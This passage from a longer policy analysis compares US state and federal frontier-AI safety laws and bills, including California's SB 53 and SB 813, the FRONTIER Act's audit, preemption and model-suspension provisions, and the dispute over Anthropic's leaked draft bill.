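Much of that report supports the rival explanation that the same companies, experts and campaign groups helped shape the rules in several places. For example, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write the report by Newsom's expert group and was a vice chair of the EU's work on transparency. State lawmakers also coordinated with each other. People who work on several bills may write similar provisions into all of them, and the bill that passes first will look like the cause of the others.

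Industry opposition explains the failed audit proposals at least as well as lock-in does, because it also explains why California's failed. It doesn't explain the outcome in Illinois unless companies fought less hard there or legislators gave their objections less weight. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what lobbyists said in Albany. If they argued that New York should ask for no more than California, SB 53 made that argument possible, whereas even without SB 53 they could have argued that audits were expensive and auditors scarce.

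Governors are another possible reason that later laws don't go further. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included that bill's shutdown duty. Sponsors dropped the duty before SB 53 became law, so they were probably responding to the veto and the controversy around the duty. In New York, Governor Hochul had six months to seek changes to RAISE between its passage and her signature.

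A governor who wanted a milder bill could still have used SB 53 as ready-made replacement text. SB 53 would then explain the law's wording but not why it became weaker, which would be due to the governor's preference. SB 53 might have made the negotiation easier without changing how strict the final law was.

The threat of federal preemption also encouraged states to match one another. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. A state that copied an existing law could argue that it had added little to the differences among state laws. Zhang and colleagues note that such an order generally cannot override a state's AI law without an act of Congress, so the pressure was more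 political than legal. Illinois passed a stricter law despite the same threat.

Opposition and the governors' veto power probably explain what happened with the audit better than anchoring does, and copying is probably the better explanation for the shared definitions and thresholds. Anchoring may still have played some part in the difficult negotiations over duties, but three enacted laws are too few to measure it.

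Michigan's bill, which includes compulsory evaluation, could provide another test. Its legislators can now look to state laws with and without that requirement, and CSIS thinks they may follow California and remove it. If they do so mainly to match the other two states, despite the Illinois law, the case for lock-in will be stronger. If they keep the requirement and borrow the Illinois text, copying will have raised the standard.

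### California's return to audits

California returned to outside checks a year after removing them from SB 53. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on September 9, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency directs a system of independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models. These bodies must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

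McNerney's press release on the California State Senate website calls the framework "voluntary", so a developer can decline an outside assessment. News headlines about new laws "requiring" audits were misleading on this part of the package.

Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive's description doesn't mention any requirement that frontier developers buy an audit. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that had added compulsory audits to SB 53.

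Earlier versions of SB 813 gave the state a larger role. The January 2026 version would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026), and the commission was still in the bill's title when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill in July. The title of the enacted law mentions only independent verification organizations.

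The two laws are modest evidence against anchoring. SB 53 did not stop California from legislating again on the same subject within a year, and the new laws address the shortage of auditors that the committee had worried about in 2025. But legislators did not restore the audit requirement they had removed. If the shortage was the real obstacle, a compulsory audit should become easier to pass as more auditors join the registry, but more auditors will make little difference if companies objected mainly to letting outsiders in.

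CSIS had reported earlier in the year that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted the independent verification model, although McNerney's release calls California's SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 also included the model. The idea of outside checks kept spreading after SB 53 left it out, mostly in forms that let the company choose.

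### Workplace exposure limits and aviation

American workplace safety law provides a much longer record of what happens after a government adopts an industry's existing standards. For its first two years, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let a new agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), adopt existing consensus standards without its usual rulemaking procedure. In 1971, OSHA adopted exposure limits for several hundred substances in workplace air. Most came from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists.

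OSHA tried to update the list in 1989 with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and set 164 new ones for substances it had not regulated. Employers challenged some limits as too strict, and unions challenged others as too weak. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule because the agency had not shown, substance by substance, that the existing risk was significant and the new limit feasible. The 1971 limits came back into force, and many remain today. OSHA acknowledges that many of its limits are outdated.

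This is a clear case of a first standard holding later ones down, but the cause was mostly procedural. OSHA considered the old limits inadequate and had tried to replace them. It could adopt them quickly in 1971, but to change them it had to justify each of hundreds of changes separately. A legislature that copies existing practice into law could create the same problem even if nobody thinks the practice is good enough.

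OSHA also greatly tightened some of its early standards. Its first limit for asbestos, in 1971, was 12 fibers per cubic centimeter of air. It cut this to 5 in 1972, 2 in 1976, 0.2 in 1986 and 0.1 in 1994, so the current limit is 120 times stricter than the original. OSHA could justify the effort of a separate rule for asbestos because doctors could point to large numbers of workers with cancer and lung disease, and unions pressed hard for action. Most other substances lacked this evidence and pressure.

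Frontier AI is more like the neglected chemicals than asbestos in one respect, because nobody can yet count the victims of the kind of catastrophe SB 53 is meant to prevent. An incident such as the Hugging Face attack can provide some of the missing evidence and political pressure, but much less than decades of medical records can.

Aviation, the precedent Wildeford cites for turning voluntary standards into federal rules, is more hopeful. Air traffic control fits his description well. Airlines opened the first control center for traffic along air routes at Newark in December 1935, and the federal government took it over in July 1936 and then extended the system across the country.

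Much of aviation law developed in a different order. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the federal government power to license pilots and inspect aircraft when passenger airlines were a very small business, so early federal rules shaped the airlines' practices as well as following them. Air traffic control supports the claim that a government can take over a voluntary practice and expand it. It gives weaker support to the claim that this usually happens when a law starts from what companies already do. Asbestos is the better example of a standard that became stricter after the government adopted it.

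### When companies promise more

People who worry about anchoring usually assume that companies' voluntary practices will stay the same. If companies start to do more, the legal minimum could rise too, because supporters of a new bill could again tell opponents that leading labs already meet its requirements.

The Illinois audit requirement may start such a process. From 2028, every large developer the law covers will need an auditor, and most will deal with the same questions about access and confidentiality that made audits controversial. DLA Piper already sees the state laws as an emerging national standard in practice, because developers do not run separate businesses for each state. Supporters in California or New York could then propose audits as something the whole industry already does, though the practice would have spread because Illinois required it rather than because a lab had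 volunteered.

Common practice can also affect companies through the courts. Wildeford points out that judges in negligence cases often look at what similar companies do when deciding what counts as reasonable care. A developer that skipped a precaution most of its rivals took could find it harder to defend itself after an accident, even if no statute mentioned the precaution. Negligence suits work only after someone has been harmed, so they are a poor substitute for a duty to prevent a catastrophe.

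Voluntary restraint does not reliably lead to a legal duty. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring a government review before the release of the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible process in which developers would release models only after proving them safe. The executive order that followed in June adopted the idea of early access for testing but, as CSIS reports, made it voluntary.

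In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. An evaluator present during a model's training could notice problems that an annual auditor would learn of months later, if at all. The pledges also go beyond what Anthropic proposed for legislation in July 2025.

As of mid-November 2026, no state appears to have made embedded evaluators compulsory. Illinois had settled on an annual audit months before the pledges, and California had just enacted its voluntary system. The nearest thing in Congress is a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in November, which would require review by outside evaluators. That would still fall short of requiring labs to let evaluators work inside the company, so even a bill written by one of the labs that made the pledge may not turn all of it into law.

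## Writing the law so that the minimum can be raised

A legislature that starts from existing practice can also decide how hard its minimum will be to raise. That depends largely on who can change the rules without a new law and whether other governments can require more. SB 53 gives officials almost no power to update its duties, but it leaves Congress and other states free to go further. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would instead have a federal official keep the duties up to date and would stop states from adding to them.

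### Who may change the rules

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. If the department reports in January 2027 that the computing threshold is too high, the Legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it, probably in September or October. Ordinary California statutes take effect the following January, so the new threshold would apply from 2028, a year after the advice.

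A year is quick for legislation, but evaluation methods can become outdated within months. Keeping the Legislature in control means no single official can quietly relax the law. But companies that opposed the original bill can lobby against every amendment, and an amendment can remove duties as easily as add them. The most likely failure is that nothing happens, because nobody has to act on the department's advice. The review also does not cover the required contents of a framework, so these would stay the same even if legislators accepted all of the advice.

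Anthropic asked for something stronger when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology develops. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a regulator with that power, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, then review them at least once a year. Each rule would go through the usual federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final version.

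This could correct a weakness in SB 53, which allows vague frameworks. The Under Secretary could, for example, require measurable thresholds. The Under Secretary would also have to define which changes are material, which would make it harder for companies to pass off a weaker framework as a clarification.

How well this power works would depend on the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without a Senate vote. An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could set the minimum no higher than current practice, or lower it later, because the bill only requires the rules to address each subject on its list. Companies could also challenge a demanding rule in court, as employers did when OSHA tried to update its exposure limits.

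If the Under Secretary did nothing, large developers would still have to publish and follow a framework one year after enactment, because the statute itself imposes that duty. The statute also requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, an outside body that judges whether their safety measures are adequate. But that duty begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room to take on the work, so it would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed one.

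The bill's rule on coverage works against raising the minimum. The Under Secretary may increase the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which can release companies from the law, but only Congress can reduce them to cover more companies. The bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But more efficient algorithms usually let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold. Legislators who expected to need a stricter law would have let the agency tighten the rules and reserved any loosening for Congress.

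Legislators can also tie a duty to standards that others keep current. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. Such a duty can change as soon as the standards or practices do, without a vote or a rulemaking. But it gives control to the people who write the standards, often committees that include the companies' own engineers, or to the companies whose conduct counts as best practice. If the leading labs weaken their practices together, the legal duty may weaken too. This is a realistic danger, because four large developers have already weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

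Naming a particular edition of a standard avoids that problem but creates the one OSHA faced after it adopted a 1968 list and could not easily replace it. Automatically adopting every later edition would let a private body change the law, which American courts do not always allow. References to standards therefore work best for technical methods, such as how to conduct an audit or protect a computer network. They are a poor way to decide how much catastrophic risk a company may impose on the public, because the companies that write the standards also profit from taking the risk.

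### Floors and ceilings

The same federal duty can be a floor or a ceiling, depending on whether the law lets states enforce stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the law also lets states enforce stricter rules, Illinois could shorten its own deadline to 24 hours. If it forbids state rules on incident reporting, no state could require a report in less than 72 hours.

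SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule without giving up a stricter state one. California's Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal rule, and California will treat it as complying with the state duty as long as it does. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53. The federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California.

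The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would probably pass this test. They would set a 72-hour deadline, compared with California's 15 days, and would cover the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. A developer could then satisfy both governments with one report. Without displacing any state law, this would remove much of the duplication that companies complain about.

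The clause covers only incident reports, although legislators could have written similar ones for frameworks and audits. Its test is stricter than the one OpenAI proposed to Newsom in August 2025, because a state office has to compare the requirements rather than accept a company's signature on another agreement. But SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

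Under Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill does not define "new". If it means obligations created after the federal law passes, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws might survive in their current form, but states could not strengthen them. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, most of those laws would become unenforceable. The words "or enforce" favor the second reading, but a court would have to decide.

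The federal ban on state rules also covers more companies than the federal duties do. The ban protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the duties apply to frontier developers, and mostly to large ones. The bill counts a frontier developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover a heavily funded research company with modest sales, which SB 53 leaves out of its main duties. But a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $900 million on AI over three years must publish a framework under SB 53 and would not have to under the FRONTIER Act. On the broader reading of Section 9, California could no longer require that developer to publish one.

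The same gap could grow if the Under Secretary raised the thresholds, because a developer could then fall outside the federal framework duty while its home state still could not impose one. There might also be a year in which neither level of government could hold a company to its framework, because the federal framework duty would begin a year after enactment, while Section 9 has no start date of its own and would ordinarily apply at once.

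The revised version that Representative Lori Trahan summarized on November 19 would replace this ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that weaker ones would be preempted. It also raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

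The comparison could be difficult because a law can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only statements in a transparency report, and only if the developer knows they are inaccurate. But the federal bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a 30-day breach of a framework could cost up to $30 million. SB 53 has the same maximum of $1 million per violation but no rule for counting violations. Comparing the laws as wholes would mean weighing a broader ban against a larger penalty. A clause-by-clause comparison would be easier for a court to apply and would let California keep its ban on false statements.

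### The case for a single national rule

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, wants national standards that give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A national minimum that states can exceed serves that aim less well than a standard they cannot exceed, because companies would still have to watch for stricter rules in 50 states.

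The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Only a few of those concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of letting states exceed the FRONTIER Act's requirements.

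At a conference on December 1, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made the practical case for federal preemption. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company cannot easily obey both rules, which is a good reason for Congress to step in. Frontier safety laws rarely conflict in this way, because a developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline and publishes the most detailed framework will usually satisfy every state.

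Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to the courts, which already set aside a state law when a company cannot obey both that law and a federal one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed a broad ban on state laws. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against an earlier federal draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. He told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and Section 9 of the July bill has no end date.

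The White House can also hinder state AI laws without an act of Congress. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. A federal minimum would protect such a bill from a preemption lawsuit after it passed, but not from political pressure beforehand.

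### The federal texts compared

Four documents from 2026 show how differently federal law could treat the states' work. Two are bills or drafts by Obernolte and Trahan, and two are proposals from Anthropic. The entries for Anthropic's draft bill are based on the first reactions to the leaked text that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected on thezvi. A dash marks a point that is unclear from the cited accounts.

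| | Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties | Transparency duties, with size tiers at $50 million and $500 million in yearly revenue | — | Large developers publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Stronger transparency provisions than FRONTIER's |
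| Audits | Licensed verifiers check compliance and judge adequacy | Testing of models | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed verifiers judge adequacy at the very largest | Auditors work continuously, but need no government license |
| Rulemaking | Federal center writes voluntary guidelines | — | Under Secretary sets minimums for frameworks and reviews them yearly | Almost none |
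| Power to stop a model | No section on it in the list of contents | Government may block or reverse deployments that fail testing | Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Only for an imminent catastrophe that no alternative would prevent |
| State laws displaced | Laws on model development, for three years | None, unless federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | The same three areas, and state orders that suspend a model |

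The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a much broader draft, with titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification as the draft's main duties for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced seven weeks later, kept much of the frontier material but left out whistleblower protection. State protections for employees would probably survive Section 9, since they do not concern a developer's own disclosures, audits or incident reports.

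The FRONTIER Act would also divide outside checking into two tasks. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as Illinois will require from 2028. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not revise unfavorable findings before the government saw them.

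The bill defines safeguards as "good enough" if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois audit has such a test. The test would let an outside body object to an inadequate framework even if the company had followed it faithfully. It would be hard to apply, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and a company that expects enormous benefits from its model could use them to justify a considerable risk.

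The bill could also do more to make companies act on a verifier's advice. A very large developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it plans to do about a report, and the verifier then gives a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not responding, but it does not list ignoring the recommendations as a violation. However, the Under Secretary may be able to require corrective action by regulation, and a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

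The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, starting with a provisional order of up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too imminent to wait. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, so the Secretary could suspend a model for up to 135 days before having to renew the order on new findings.

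Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the suspension until the final order, which might come six weeks after the suspension began. A company that violated an order could be penalized $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No American state has given its officials a comparable power over frontier models, and no large developer volunteered to be subject to one when SB 53 passed. This part of the bill goes well beyond making existing practice compulsory.

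Another House bill would require earlier checks on models. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. That protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could end up approving dangerous models by default.

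### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers its own bill. The text leaked, and several people who had supported SB 53 or the company's earlier positions criticized it sharply. Their main complaints were that the bill would displace stronger state laws and that it fell short of conditions Anthropic had set in June.

Anthropic had written in its Advanced AI Framework that Congress should not displace state law unless it passed a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, argued that by this standard the draft bill should not have displaced any state law. He said it was weaker than the June framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, including on internal use, reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk it covered.

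Bores also complained that the draft "closely matches" the June framework, which he said was no longer enough after the Hugging Face attack. His two criticisms can both be right if the draft follows the framework in outline but weakens parts of it. The draft appears to weaken the power to stop a model, because it requires much more than a failed test before that power can be used.

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected most strongly to that bar. As he read the draft, the government would have to show that a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines was imminent and that no alternative would prevent it. A court would not defer to the agency's judgment, and it would have to consider how a restriction would harm the developer but would not be told to consider the harm of inaction. Another provision appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. Calvin concluded that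 the bill would protect people less against catastrophic risks than existing law does.

If Calvin's reading is right, the provision could affect cases such as Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI. A court that wanted to stop the company from using a model until it fixed its test environment might find that only the federal government could order this. The FRONTIER Act is less restrictive because it preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, such as the public nuisance and unfair competition laws that Bonta's suit relies on.

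Mowshowitz thought the timing made the bill worse. He had warned that the industry would try to displace state laws in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of a new Congress, and he was angry to find Anthropic promoting a bill of that type. He accused the company's policy staff of putting concerns about its business interests and political risks ahead of safety, though he admitted he had not yet had time to read the whole text.

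Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, did read the bill and was kinder. He called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier labs had. He preferred some of its provisions to the FRONTIER Act's, including auditors who work at a company continuously and have better access to information. But he considered it weaker overall, mainly because it had almost no rulemaking and a much narrower power to stop a model. He thought new bills should go further than FRONTIER because political support for safety rules had grown since July.

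Bullock also noticed that the auditors would not need a government license. Companies would choose and pay them, so auditors might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's license if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which would give verifiers a reason not to be lenient.

Bullock saw a reason for Anthropic's caution about executive power. A president who disliked a particular AI company could misuse broad powers to write rules or shut down models, so even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit those powers. Anthropic had experienced this problem directly when the government suspended its models in June 2026. The journalist Kelsey Piper offered a less flattering version of the same explanation, concluding that Anthropic was more afraid of an executive branch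 that could stop it on short notice than its warnings about AI would suggest.

Anthropic's earlier statements partly support the more sympathetic explanation. Long before the suspension, the company had worried about early court orders against developers and rigid government standards, and the draft is consistent with both concerns. The draft is harder to reconcile with the company's September 2025 request that regulators be able to update SB 53's rules, or with its June 2026 proposal to let the government block deployments. Anthropic may have changed its mind about how far it could trust the officials who would hold those powers.

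That concern justifies limits on how the government uses its power, but not necessarily a test as demanding as the one Calvin describes. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to give written reasons, notify Congress within three days, and prove at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. The bill also makes this process the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a president could still act against a company on other grounds, and the company would have to wait weeks for a court to review a provisional order. Earlier court review would address the risk of abuse more directly than a rule that makes every shutdown difficult, including justified ones.

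Fear of the executive also doesn't explain why the draft would take powers away from the states. A company that distrusts the president could reasonably want state legislatures and courts to keep some authority, since the president does not control them. The draft would instead let only the federal government suspend a model, and would make that power hard to use. The more likely reason seems to be Anthropic's interest in a uniform national rule, which its competitors share.

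### The bills in December 2026

None of the four documents had become law by early December. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, and its authors do not appear to have introduced it formally before turning to the narrower FRONTIER Act. The Advanced AI Framework is a policy proposal, not a bill. Anthropic's draft was still circulating in November, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

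The FRONTIER Act is further along, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action as of September after the House referred it to two committees on July 23. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with her revised version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

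Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, expires and has to be reintroduced. The next Congress will be more favorable to a floor. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and the bill's Democratic author now supports letting states go further. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and President Trump could veto the result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

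Republicans who want a uniform national rule could ask for a ceiling in return for their votes. Democrats would then have to decide how much federal regulation would justify losing stricter state laws. A ceiling would do less harm if a capable regulator could strengthen the federal law than if the law's duties were fixed, but the states would be relying on that regulator to act. The states could protect themselves by insisting on an expiry date for the ceiling, or on a clause that restores their powers if the Under Secretary misses a deadline. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains neither provision.
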